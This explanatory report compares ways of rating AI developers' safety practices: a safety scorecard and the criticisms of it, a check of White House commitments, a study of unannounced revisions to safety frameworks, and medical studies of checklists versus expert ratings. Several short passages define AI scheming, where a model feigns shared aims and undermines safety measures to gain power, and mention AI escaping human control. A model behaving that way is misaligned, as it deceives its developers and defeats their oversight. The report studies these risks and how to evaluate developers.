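| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 |
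| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1.6 |
| **Total** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% | – |

A model is scheming when it pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. The scheming category has the second-highest weight but hardly affects the ranking, because no developer scores above 8% on it. The safety research category has two-thirds of scheming's weight but more than seven times its effect on the ranking.

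### Overlapping items and easily broken pledges

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, posted a long list of objections to the 2024 version. One was that it triple-counted work on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't easily check). The training category gave a developer twice as many points for having someone do this work as for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Two other categories, on scalable alignment and on the developer's alignment programme, rewarded much the same thing.

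Double counting can give one practice far more weight than any single line of a scorecard shows. Suppose three categories are each worth 15% of the total, and having an alignment research team earns a third of the points in each. The team then adds 5% of the total in each category, or 15% overall.

Items that usually go together aren't necessarily double counted, though. Hiring researchers and using their methods on a released model are different achievements, so a scorecard could reasonably reward both. But Hendrycks pointed out that the item on scalable oversight didn't require a developer to use the method on its main models. The 2025 version has a single category for research. xAI scored 1% on its category for assessing risks and 28% on its category for sharing information about them, so the two measure different things, even though they sound as if they might overlap.

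Hendrycks also thought that voluntary commitments earned too many points, since companies can easily break them. But some of his other comments implied that commitments deserved more credit. He was surprised that Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment after signing the White House commitments. He also wanted OpenAI to get credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

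Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, for example, that amount would be 1.25% of its capacity by mid-2027. Hendrycks answered that he had heard OpenAI staff outside the team complain that the team had too much computing power. Readers of a scorecard can't check private conversations, though he may have been right at the time. OpenAI disbanded the team later that month, and another reader asked whether the company's score for its alignment programme should now be zero.

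### Too much about rogue AI?

The site said it covered extreme risks, but Hendrycks thought it focused mainly on AI escaping human control and gave too little weight to risks such as biological weapons. He wanted the site to be open about that perspective. He also called the scorecard too quirky to put social pressure on companies.

Stein-Perlman thanked him and weakly agreed with the comments overall, but disputed some of the facts. The 2025 page does state his main worry, that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. It also gives scheming almost twice the weight of misuse, so he hadn't changed his priorities to suit his critics.

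In the 2025 figures, that choice affects the developers' scores more than their ranking. Without the scheming category, the totals for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would rise to about 34%, 24% and 21%, and their order would stay the same. Dropping the category wouldn't entirely remove the emphasis on loss of control, because some of the other categories cover it too.

### Do large companies get too little credit?

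Hendrycks thought the 2024 security scores looked backwards, since the younger companies scored better than Google and Microsoft, which had spent years protecting their cloud services. Stein-Perlman shared the impression that Google's security was better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but said he couldn't find objective criteria that would show it from public information, and asked for suggestions. Hendrycks mentioned the physical keys that Google staff use to log in, but wasn't sure what a good checklist would contain.

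Stein-Perlman published a security ranking that he thought was probably wrong, because the evidence that would have corrected it wasn't public. He put disclaimers in several places, including the homepage, but a reader who looked only at the scores could easily miss them.

The 2025 version instead tests whether a developer is preparing to protect its models from the most capable state-level attackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Google DeepMind leads with 5%, and Microsoft has 0%. Stein-Perlman wrote in his newsletter that developers' published plans fell well short of this standard. A company could therefore have excellent ordinary security and still score close to zero. This stricter test makes the low scores easier to defend, but the scores leave out the advantage Hendrycks was talking about.

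He similarly complained that the internal governance criteria favoured companies with unusual legal structures and gave no credit for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, which older companies are more likely to have. He also questioned giving companies points for not using non-disparagement agreements. That item looks less odd now that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers have marked Meta down for enforcing such an agreement.

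A reader called Linch pointed out that a developer inside a large technology company may be under less pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic to take risks with AI, because it has other sources of revenue. A list of safety actions can't capture that difference, even with better governance criteria, because it comes from a company's position in the market.

### Open weights and required safeguards

The 2024 deployment category called for developers to keep their most powerful models private or offer them through an API, which lets customers use a model without downloading it. Alternatively, a developer could name a risk assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. Hendrycks read this as penalizing open release, which he didn't consider clearly bad. He noted that Meta held back many image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was already weighing harms against benefits.

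Another reader, who had given feedback on the scorecard before the launch, at first thought Hendrycks was mistaken but then agreed with him. A developer with a good risk assessment could release its model's weights and still meet the first criterion. But it would lose points on other criteria that required specific safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, because nobody can impose those checks on people who have already downloaded the model. The developer would lose points several times for one decision, which is another form of double counting.

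The same reader argued that some of the required safeguards weren't worth adopting for the models of 2024, which posed little risk, and that a sensible developer might have a credible plan to introduce them later. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He suggested giving credit either for checking identities now or for showing readiness to do so once a model reached a reasonably low danger threshold. He had put little effort into such details because he didn't think they would change any developer's score. He admitted that some text on his site contradicted the principle by saying that the criteria required private weights.

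The other reader noticed that giving credit for readiness brings back the problem of pledges, because a developer might earn points just by saying it will act later. Asking for a demonstration would help, such as having the developer run its identity checks on a small group of customers. For security, this reader thought only actual protection should count.

By 2025, the misuse category covered only API deployment, and only preparation for models that could enable catastrophic harm. Meta and DeepSeek scored 0% on it, but so did xAI, which kept its flagship model closed. The zeros alone are therefore not evidence that the scorecard penalized openness.

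The critics were right that a developer shouldn't fail simply because it lacks safeguards that only a hosted model can have. But open release can still be unsafe, and a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so it needs to assess the risks thoroughly beforehand. Mistral, defending its open models in 2026, told Axios that it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable argument for openness, but it doesn't show how carefully Mistral checked its own models before releasing them.

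### Should the percentages be shown at all?

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then displayed so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and conveyed real information, and that he didn't know a good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

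Oliver Habryka, who helped design the site, defended the numbers as a guide to the text. He argued that they let readers go straight to the categories where companies differed most instead of facing a huge amount of prose. The July figures support his argument, since 32 of the 49 category scores are 5% or lower, and a reader can quickly find the other 17, where a developer has done something substantial enough to look into.

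Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to put scores on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Many readers disagreed with him, but nobody in the thread answered his question. A score of 100% would presumably mean that a developer had done everything Stein-Perlman asked for in a category, though the developer might still be unsafe. OpenAI's 37% for safety research doesn't correspond to any measurable quantity, and the difference between 37% and 40% has no clear meaning.

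Some of the differences in the totals are big enough that even quite large errors would not reverse them. OpenAI would have needed 46% for risk assessment, instead of 32%, to overtake Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind would have needed 53% in the same category, instead of 29%, to overtake Anthropic. Smaller errors in several categories could together have the same effect, but they would be unlikely to raise Meta's 5% to OpenAI's 17%. The finer distinctions are much less useful. xAI and Microsoft both have 3%, but xAI earned most of it by sharing information about risks, while Microsoft earned most of it through research.

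Broad bands such as "almost nothing", "some" and "substantial" would have guided readers to nearly the same evidence without suggesting that Stein-Perlman could tell 2% from 3%. But they would also have hidden some real differences, perhaps including the gap between Anthropic's 68% and OpenAI's 37% for research. Habryka's argument justifies a visual guide, but it doesn't require percentages accurate to a single point.

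Stein-Perlman had already tried publishing information without scores in July 2024, when he added a page of "integrity incidents", such as broken promises, to AI Lab Watch. He had planned to compare the companies but gave up because he had little confidence in the overall judgements he could justify to readers. One reader asked what to conclude from the short section on Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman thought it meant a little, but warned that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that people around him were especially aware of Anthropic. He also knew of no incidents at xAI apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety. Without scores, readers could still rank the companies by the length of each section, which is a worse measure than a rough percentage.

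### Relying on one person

A single evaluator can apply the same standard to every developer and respond quickly. Stein-Perlman reviewed xAI's new framework in his newsletter within weeks of its publication in August 2025. He also started a companion site on developers' tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Lab Watch described that site as nearly the only analysis of its kind.

But with only one evaluator, there is no second set of scores to compare, so nobody knows whether another careful person would have given Anthropic 44% for risk assessment or 30%. Stein-Perlman also knew more about some companies than others, which could have affected their ranking. One reader complained that the site gave no information about his credentials. AI Lab Watch acknowledged that the scores on individual criteria and the weights were "largely judgment calls".

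Publishing every part of the scorecard let readers find the judgments they disagreed with, though those judgments were still just as personal. Hendrycks, for instance, quoted the site's claim that other leading developers published basically no alignment research and answered it with specific papers from Meta. He considered those papers general capabilities work himself, but he wanted Stein-Perlman to explain what counted as alignment research. In the 2025 version, Meta has 28% for safety research. Another reader asked for a way to try different weights, and Stein-Perlman offered a spreadsheet. He then noticed that some of its totals were a point higher than the site's, probably because the site rounded down.

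Readers could contest a score, but Stein-Perlman decided whether to change it. He had no panel to consult and no formal procedure for objections like the one in the transparency index. He acknowledged at the launch that a version designed for public attention would need a credible organisation, recognised experts and a set scoring process. He expected someone else to produce one soon, and the Future of Life Institute published its first index that December.

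When he stopped maintaining the scorecard, nobody took over, so his scores don't reflect Anthropic's later retreat on pausing.

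## Checking promises one at a time

Stein-Perlman had to decide for himself what a responsible developer should do. A rater can avoid much of that decision by using a company's own promises as the standard and checking them one by one. Wang and colleagues did this in August 2025 with the promises that 16 companies had made to the White House. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) looks more narrowly at whether developers tell readers what they changed when they rewrite the commitments in their safety frameworks.

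### Thirty questions from a three-page document

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments cover eight topics, often in vague terms. In one sentence, companies promise to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Wang and colleagues turned that sentence into four yes-or-no indicators and the whole document into 30, each tied to an exact excerpt.

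Two raters independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%) and disagreed on 117, or about seven per company. If each rater marked 53% of the items as met, which is the final average, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51, compared with about 0.68 for the first transparency index.

The whole team discussed each disagreement and tightened the criteria as it went. Under the final criteria, a company earns the point for outside red teaming only if it organises an exercise for that purpose, so Adobe's bug bounty didn't qualify. Sharing information with the government counts only if the information isn't public and the company shares it regularly and on its own initiative, which rules out testifying to the Senate. To show that it empowers its trust and safety team, a company must name the team and describe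 its resources or authority. Of the 16 companies, only Google and Inflection did this.

Criteria like these make a score much easier to check. But the team wrote them while looking at the evidence, so they fit the cases that had already proved difficult and might not settle new ones. Wang and colleagues report no second round of independent scoring under the finished criteria, so the 75.6% probably understates how well the criteria work now, by an unknown amount.

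A narrow criterion can also exclude relevant facts. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined those steps. An expert panel could have weighed the partnerships against the encryption.

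### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own publications, collected up to the end of 2024. They thought this was fair because each company controls what it publishes, and because the companies had made their promises in public and spoken in favour of transparency. But only one of the eight commitments is a promise to publish anything, and a company has a good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its models from theft.

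A score of 0 can mean that the team found nothing, or that it found something and judged it insufficient. Readers can tell which from the published reasons. Anthropic has six zeros, two of them because the team found no relevant evidence. OpenAI has five, one of them for that reason. If a reader counted those three zeros as ones, the most generous of the three treatments that Mushkani describes, both companies would score 26 out of 30, and OpenAI's lead (83.3% to 80.0%) would disappear.

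When a promise didn't apply to a company, the team did the opposite and awarded the point. This has a large effect on the best and worst results.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
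| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |

Watermarking comes first. Half the companies make no audio or image models and got all four points automatically, which raised the average, but the other eight still averaged about 84%, enough to put it first on their own. Apple, which does make such models, scored 0% on watermarking and had the lowest total, 13.3%.

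Wang and colleagues' average score for protecting model weights is 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which got all three points in the detailed scores because the team didn't consider it a developer of frontier models. If it had got none, the average would be 16.7%. The same three points explain why Palantir's total is 36.7% in the text and 46.7% in the detailed scores. Half of its 14 points in the detailed scores are for promises that didn't apply to it. Without those promises, it would score 7 out of 23, or 30%.

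Judging by the public evidence, protecting model weights is the worst-kept commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three.

### When the promise itself changes

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues observed that, without a log of changes, outsiders can hardly tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or weakened it. Zhu set out to measure how much of each revision developers disclose.

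Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks that could still be found, and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. A commitment is any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". The comparison produced 710 commitments. Each commitment in the older version stays the same, gets stronger, gets weaker, disappears or moves to another document, and the newer version may add others. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

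The next step is to read the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu asks whether someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. Three real changes show the possible answers:

- Announced: Meta used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. It now allows release with strong enough safeguards, and its changelog states the change.
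- Partially announced: Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule.
- Silent: OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The new version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the changelog's twelve items covers this.

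The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader couldn't identify from the developer's account. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient version doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Suppose an invented developer makes five material changes.

| Change to the framework | Developer's account | Code |
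|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months, not every three | "We now test every six months instead of three" | Announced |
| New promise to publish incident reports | "We will publish incident reports" | Announced |
| Outside experts "may" review results, not "will" | "We updated our approach to outside review" | Partially announced |
| Higher danger threshold | "We refined our thresholds" | Partially announced |
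| No more yearly audit with published findings and a reply from the board | Nothing | Silent |

The strict rate is 3/5, or 60%, and the lenient rate is 1/5, or 20%.

### Most changes go at least partly unannounced

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight pairs. These contain 392 material changes, of which 252 are silent under the strict rule (64%) and 118 under the lenient rule (30%). The difference of 134 consists of changes where the developer named the topic and left readers to find out what had happened. Strict rates range from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

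Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned the topic of a change about as often whether they had weakened or strengthened the commitment, but they were less likely to state the direction when they had weakened it. For example, Google DeepMind stopped using a doubling of the pace of AI progress to illustrate one threshold, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

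The evidence for this difference is moderate. It rests on only 54 strengthenings, and half the pairs have four or fewer. Zhu's significance test (p = 0.022) treats all the changes as independent, although changes made in one revision share an author and a changelog. But the difference is in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write changelogs may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

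One remedy is to publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic has done so for five revisions, which Zhu scores as having zero silent changes by definition and leaves out of the totals. A check of one of these found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Two of them would have been silent under the strict rule if Anthropic had published only its changelog and version history. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, in February 2026, which dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Of that revision's 86 material changes, 58 were silent under the strict rule. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

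California requires developers to justify a material change within 30 days, and the EU's code of practice requires a changelog stating how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both with general statements, and proposes requiring developers to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. The list would be more useful than a redline alone, because a developer could score zero with a redline that marks hundreds of trivial edits without showing which ones matter, much as a company can earn transparency points through paperwork.

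### How far do the coders agree?

An AI model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. To test the results, the same model coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes.

Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that coders produced (Dₒ) with the disagreement to expect by chance (Dₑ):

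α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each mark ten items as 0 or 1. They disagree on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.40. Their 20 marks include 14 zeros and 6 ones, so the probability that two marks picked at random differ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, about 0.095, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

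Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer alpha to kappa, partly because alpha calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled answers. Alpha can also handle missing answers.

The last column below leaves out rows that required no choice about the announcement, such as those where nothing material had changed, because they are easy to agree on and inflate the figures in the middle column.

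| Comparison | Was the change material? | Was it announced? All rows | Was it announced? Rows with a real choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Repeat runs with the codes Zhu had adjudicated | – | 0.69–0.71 | – |
| Repeat runs with the final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Two other Claude models with the final codes (50 rows) | 0.94 and 1.00 | – | 0.59 and 0.60 |

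The model is very consistent about whether a change is material. But three runs of one model with the same instructions mainly test what Hayes and Krippendorff call stability, where a coder repeats its own answers, rather than reproducibility, where different coders working independently reach the same ones. On announcements, the model agreed with Zhu clearly less than it agreed with itself, because it recorded partial announcements far more often than Zhu did.

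Zhu then reread all 249 rows on which any run had disagreed. Fresh copies of the model coded those rows blind, and Zhu settled the remaining differences. This process changed 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced. Agreement with the repeat runs then rose to about 0.85, but this is weak evidence that the final codes are right, because those runs' disagreements had prompted the changes.

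The revision hardly changed the strict rate, which went from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict figure therefore deserves much more confidence. It is still somewhat uncertain, because most of the two other Claude models' disagreements with Zhu were over whether a change was fully or only partially announced. Their alphas of about 0.60 are below 0.667, the level Zhu cites as the minimum for tentative conclusions. But their codes give strict rates of 52% and 55% on the 50-row sample, compared with 58% under the final codes, so the overall finding doesn't depend on one model's reading.

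No second human coded anything independently, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. The same person wrote the rules, had a hypothesis and settled the disputes. All the AI coders were Claude models, and 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own framework. The coders don't appear to have favoured Anthropic, since its strict rate is 62%, compared with 66% for the others combined. Adding models from other companies would be an easy but partial check. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that models from different companies can make the same errors.

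A single human coder wouldn't settle the matter either. As *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out, when a model and a person disagree, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the rule may allow both readings. Several people would have to code the same rows to show whether they agree with one another more than they agree with the models. Zhu has published the 50-row sample and its instructions, so another team could do this fairly quickly.

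### Splitting one commitment into three

Coders working from the same framework and changelog can agree on every row and still get different rates if they divide the text differently. In the invented example, the lost audit promise counted as one commitment. Another coder might reasonably see three: to hold a yearly audit, to publish its findings and to have the board reply. That coder would count seven material changes, three of them silent and two partially announced. The strict rate would rise from 60% to 5/7, or 71%, and the lenient rate from 20% to 3/7, or 43%.

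Splitting can also lower the rates. If the coder leaves the audit promise whole but splits the announced promise about incident reports into three announced parts, the strict rate falls to 3/7, or 43%. In practice, though, finer splitting probably tends to raise the strict rate, because developers usually describe their changes by theme, and each theme can cover many commitments.

Zhu tested this by grouping the changes into 170 sections of the frameworks. If one announced change makes a whole section count as announced, the strict rate drops from 64% to 49%. If a section counts as silent when more than half its changes are silent, the rate is 58%. The 64% figure suits a reader who cares about a particular commitment, while the section figures suit one who only wants to know which parts of the document to reread.

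Wang and colleagues divided the commitment on public reporting into seven indicators and the one on rewards for reporting flaws into two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much in a company's total. Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% when every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% when every commitment does.

### What the coder still has to decide

Zhu published the codes, the quoted passages and the program that calculates the results, so outsiders can see how much the results would change under other rules. The alternative figures in the first and third rows below follow from the published counts but are not Zhu's own.

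| Decision | Zhu's rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes no account of its changes | Leave it out: 64% strict, 30% lenient | Count its changes as silent: 71% strict, 43% lenient |
| A commitment gets stronger in one way and weaker in another | Count it as weaker: 75% of changes are weakenings | Leave it out: 70% |
| A framework gains a new commitment | Leave it out: 75% of changes are weakenings | Count it as a strengthening: 48% |

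The first rule is generous to xAI, which explained nothing and so has no silent revision rate. Wang and colleagues would have given it a score of zero. Zhu's choice is consistent with measuring how complete an account is, but ranking developers by the rate would reward a company for publishing no account.

The rule for counting new commitments matters even more. The 75% covers only changes to existing promises, but developers also added 173 new ones, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If all of these count as strengthenings, slightly under half of all material changes weakened the frameworks. That figure may understate the weakening, since a new commitment can be trivial, but the 75% alone would overstate it for the frameworks as a whole.

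Both studies also count every item equally. In Zhu's data, Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause counts the same as Microsoft's move to yearly discussions. A panel of experts could grade the importance of the 230 weakenings using the quoted passages, which would be much less work than comparing the frameworks from scratch.

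## Experiments comparing checklists with expert judgement in medicine and psychology

Having coders record safety practices and experts grade them makes sense only if experts can see quality that a checklist misses. No one appears to have tested this on AI developers, but medical schools have tested it many times on students and doctors. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied the related question of whether experts who have the facts in front of them forecast better than a simple formula.

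### Marking doctors at timed stations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools have used since the 1970s, candidates move through a series of timed stations. Each station has one task, such as stitching skin or interviewing an actor who plays a patient, and every candidate gets the same tasks. An examiner scores the candidate using a checklist, a global rating or both.

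A checklist names specific actions, and the examiner marks each one as done or not done. In a global rating, the examiner judges how well the candidate performed. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, studied an examination that used both. Its checklist included recognising a blocked airway and supplying oxygen, and its global rating was a single mark out of ten for how well the doctor could work independently in an emergency department. In other global ratings, the examiner grades several aspects of the performance, such as efficiency and preparation, and adds up the grades.

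Researchers who study these examinations have a big advantage over anyone rating AI developers, because they know roughly how skilled the candidates are before marking starts. If a form scores beginners higher than doctors with years of practice, the form is probably flawed.

### The penalty for expertise

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested 14 medical students, 14 residents (qualified doctors still in training) and 14 family physicians. The family physicians got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

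The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. Beginners don't know which questions matter, so they ask all of them. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015) write in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* that more advanced trainees skip steps. On a checklist, they can lose a mark for each step they skip.

Take an invented checklist of 20 questions for a psychiatric interview, of which 15 are routine and 5 settle the diagnosis. A student asks 14 of the routine questions and 3 of the decisive ones, and scores 17 out of 20, or 85%. An experienced doctor spots the likely problem early, asks 6 routine questions and all 5 decisive ones, and scores 55%. If the list had only the decisive questions, the student would get 60% and the doctor 100%. The examiners could also keep all 20 and give each decisive question a weight of w. The doctor then comes first if

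6 + 5w > 14 + 3w

which means that w has to be more than 4. So the penalty depends on which items are on the list and how much they count, and a yes/no format doesn't have to produce it. Some medical schools now use checklists of this improved kind. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe lists that cover only the essential parts of a task, group small steps together and give items different weights.

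The experiment by Hodges and colleagues was small, with only two stations, both in psychiatry. In 2019, Wood and Pugh pointed out that the belief that checklists penalise experts rested mainly on this study. The penalty may be especially likely to appear in psychiatry, because a doctor can reach a diagnosis by many routes, whereas a surgeon can't skip a step such as closing the wound. Global ratings can also favour senior candidates, since examiners can often tell from a candidate's age and manner that they have practised for years, and may give them credit for it.

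### Does the penalty appear elsewhere?

Wood and Pugh looked for the same pattern at 27 stations, from three sittings of a nine-station examination for residents in internal medicine. At 13 stations, checklist scores and global ratings rose equally with each year of training. At only one station, the global ratings rose while the checklist scores didn't. The other 13 fitted neither description.

The penalty is therefore not a general feature of checklists. But all of these candidates were in their first four years of residency, whereas the checklist used by Hodges and colleagues failed with established family physicians. Both results could be right if a checklist tracks people's progress fairly well until they are competent and then stops working.

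*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. In each study, examiners used both kinds of form to assess work on simulators, such as mannequins. The review defines a checklist as a form with only yes/no items, and a global rating scale as any form with more than two levels per item. SaferAI's 65 criteria have seven levels each, so they are a global rating scale by that definition.

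The table shows the pooled reliability figures, where 1 is perfect consistency.

| Consistency of scores | Checklist | Global rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The first row is the most direct test of whether judgement makes scores less consistent, and it shows almost no difference. The other two rows favour global scales but are harder to interpret. Items on a checklist often cover separate skills, so there is no reason to expect them to agree closely, and only four studies reported how closely they did. Grades on a global scale may agree because good doctors are good at most things, or because of a halo effect. Nearly all the studies with several stations also used the same global scale at every station but a different checklist for each task.

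Scores on the two forms had a correlation of 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variance. The correlation was close to that between two examiners using the same form, which suggests that changing the form altered the scores about as much as changing the examiner. The true effect of changing the form is probably larger, because in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both, and an examiner who has just ticked nearly every box on one is unlikely to rate the performance as poor on the other.

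Checklists and global scales usually distinguished levels of training equally well, and when they differed, the global scale typically did better. Ilgen and colleagues caution that nearly all the tasks were technical, such as surgery and endoscopy. The researchers who ran the studies had also chosen candidates with very different amounts of training, which tends to raise reliability.

### Keeping the forms apart

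One older trial, which Read and colleagues cite in support of global ratings, kept the checklist from influencing the global rating by using the two methods on different students. All 96 medical students were finishing their pre-clinical studies and went through the same eight stations. Examiners marked 39 of them with detailed checklists and gave the other 57 a single global rating at each station. The two methods were equally reliable, both between examiners and between stations, and correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test.

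The trial shows that examiners can form a consistent impression without first completing a checklist. No student was marked both ways, so it can't show whether the two methods would rank the same people differently. All the students were at the same stage, so it also can't show whether either method distinguishes levels of expertise.

Read and colleagues had 12 examiners watch videos of the same 12 veterinary students at four stations and fill in both a checklist and a global scale for each performance. Six examiners had experience of marking these examinations, and six had none. Reliability for the experienced group was 0.76 with the checklist and 0.86 with the global scale. For the inexperienced group it was 0.42 and 0.70. The 0.42 is surprising because people often recommend checklists for inexperienced raters. However, the examiners always filled in the checklist first, and this practice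 may have made their global ratings more consistent.

Because every examiner marked every student, Read and colleagues could measure how much examiners differed in harshness. Among experienced examiners, these differences accounted for 16% of the variance in global ratings and 4% in checklist scores, though the newcomers showed no such gap. Differences in harshness can change the ranking when different examiners mark different candidates.

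Raters can still disagree when they use an explicit list. Dankbaar and colleagues had eight examiners watch 22 recorded emergency-care tests. Agreement was 0.30 on whether the doctor had taken the critical decisions correctly, 0.39 on whether they were timely, and 0.50 on the global rating. The examiners came from different specialties, such as surgery and anaesthesiology, and turned out to disagree about which items were relevant. Raters using a safety checklist could disagree in the same way if they came from different fields, such as machine learning, law and security.

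Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists, but their results cannot fully support this. The recordings covered two easy cases, on which doctors in the live examination had averaged 92% and 96% on the checklist. Easy items tend to lower measured agreement.

*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) is the medical study that most resembles a rating of AI developers, because the examiner judged a finished product. Fifteen interns, 15 residents and 15 consultants each recorded an ultrasound scan of the same healthy man's heart. An expert then rated the recordings without knowing who had made them, so nobody could get credit for looking experienced. Level of expertise correlated at 0.76 with the global ratings and 0.74 with the checklist scores. Both forms separated all three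 groups, and neither penalised the consultants. The checklist items were graded from 0 to 5, so the study compared a detailed form with a general one and did not test yes/no marking.

A second expert rated ten of the recordings. The two experts' agreement was 0.95 on the total checklist score but only 0.61 on the global rating. When Nielsen and colleagues used the average checklist score instead of the total, agreement fell to 0.66. The total counted every missing image as zero, so the experts may have agreed closely mainly because it is easy to see whether an image is missing. Raters could agree closely on a checklist of published documents for the same reason, even if they would disagree about the documents' quality.

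### Expert forecasts against formulas

The examination studies are about what a rater should record. A separate question is how to combine those facts into an overall judgement. An expert can do this in their head, as members of the AI Safety Index panel do within each domain, or someone can apply the same formula to every case.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each person, such as their age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. This was in effect a checklist with equal weights. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed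 on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing formulas with expert judgement. By Grove and Meehl's account, the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study, although the experts often had more information. Meehl accepted that researchers need both clinical experience and statistics to get ideas and test them. His argument was about the narrower, practical case of making a decision from a file of facts about a person, where "using both" doesn't settle what to do if the formula and the expert disagree.

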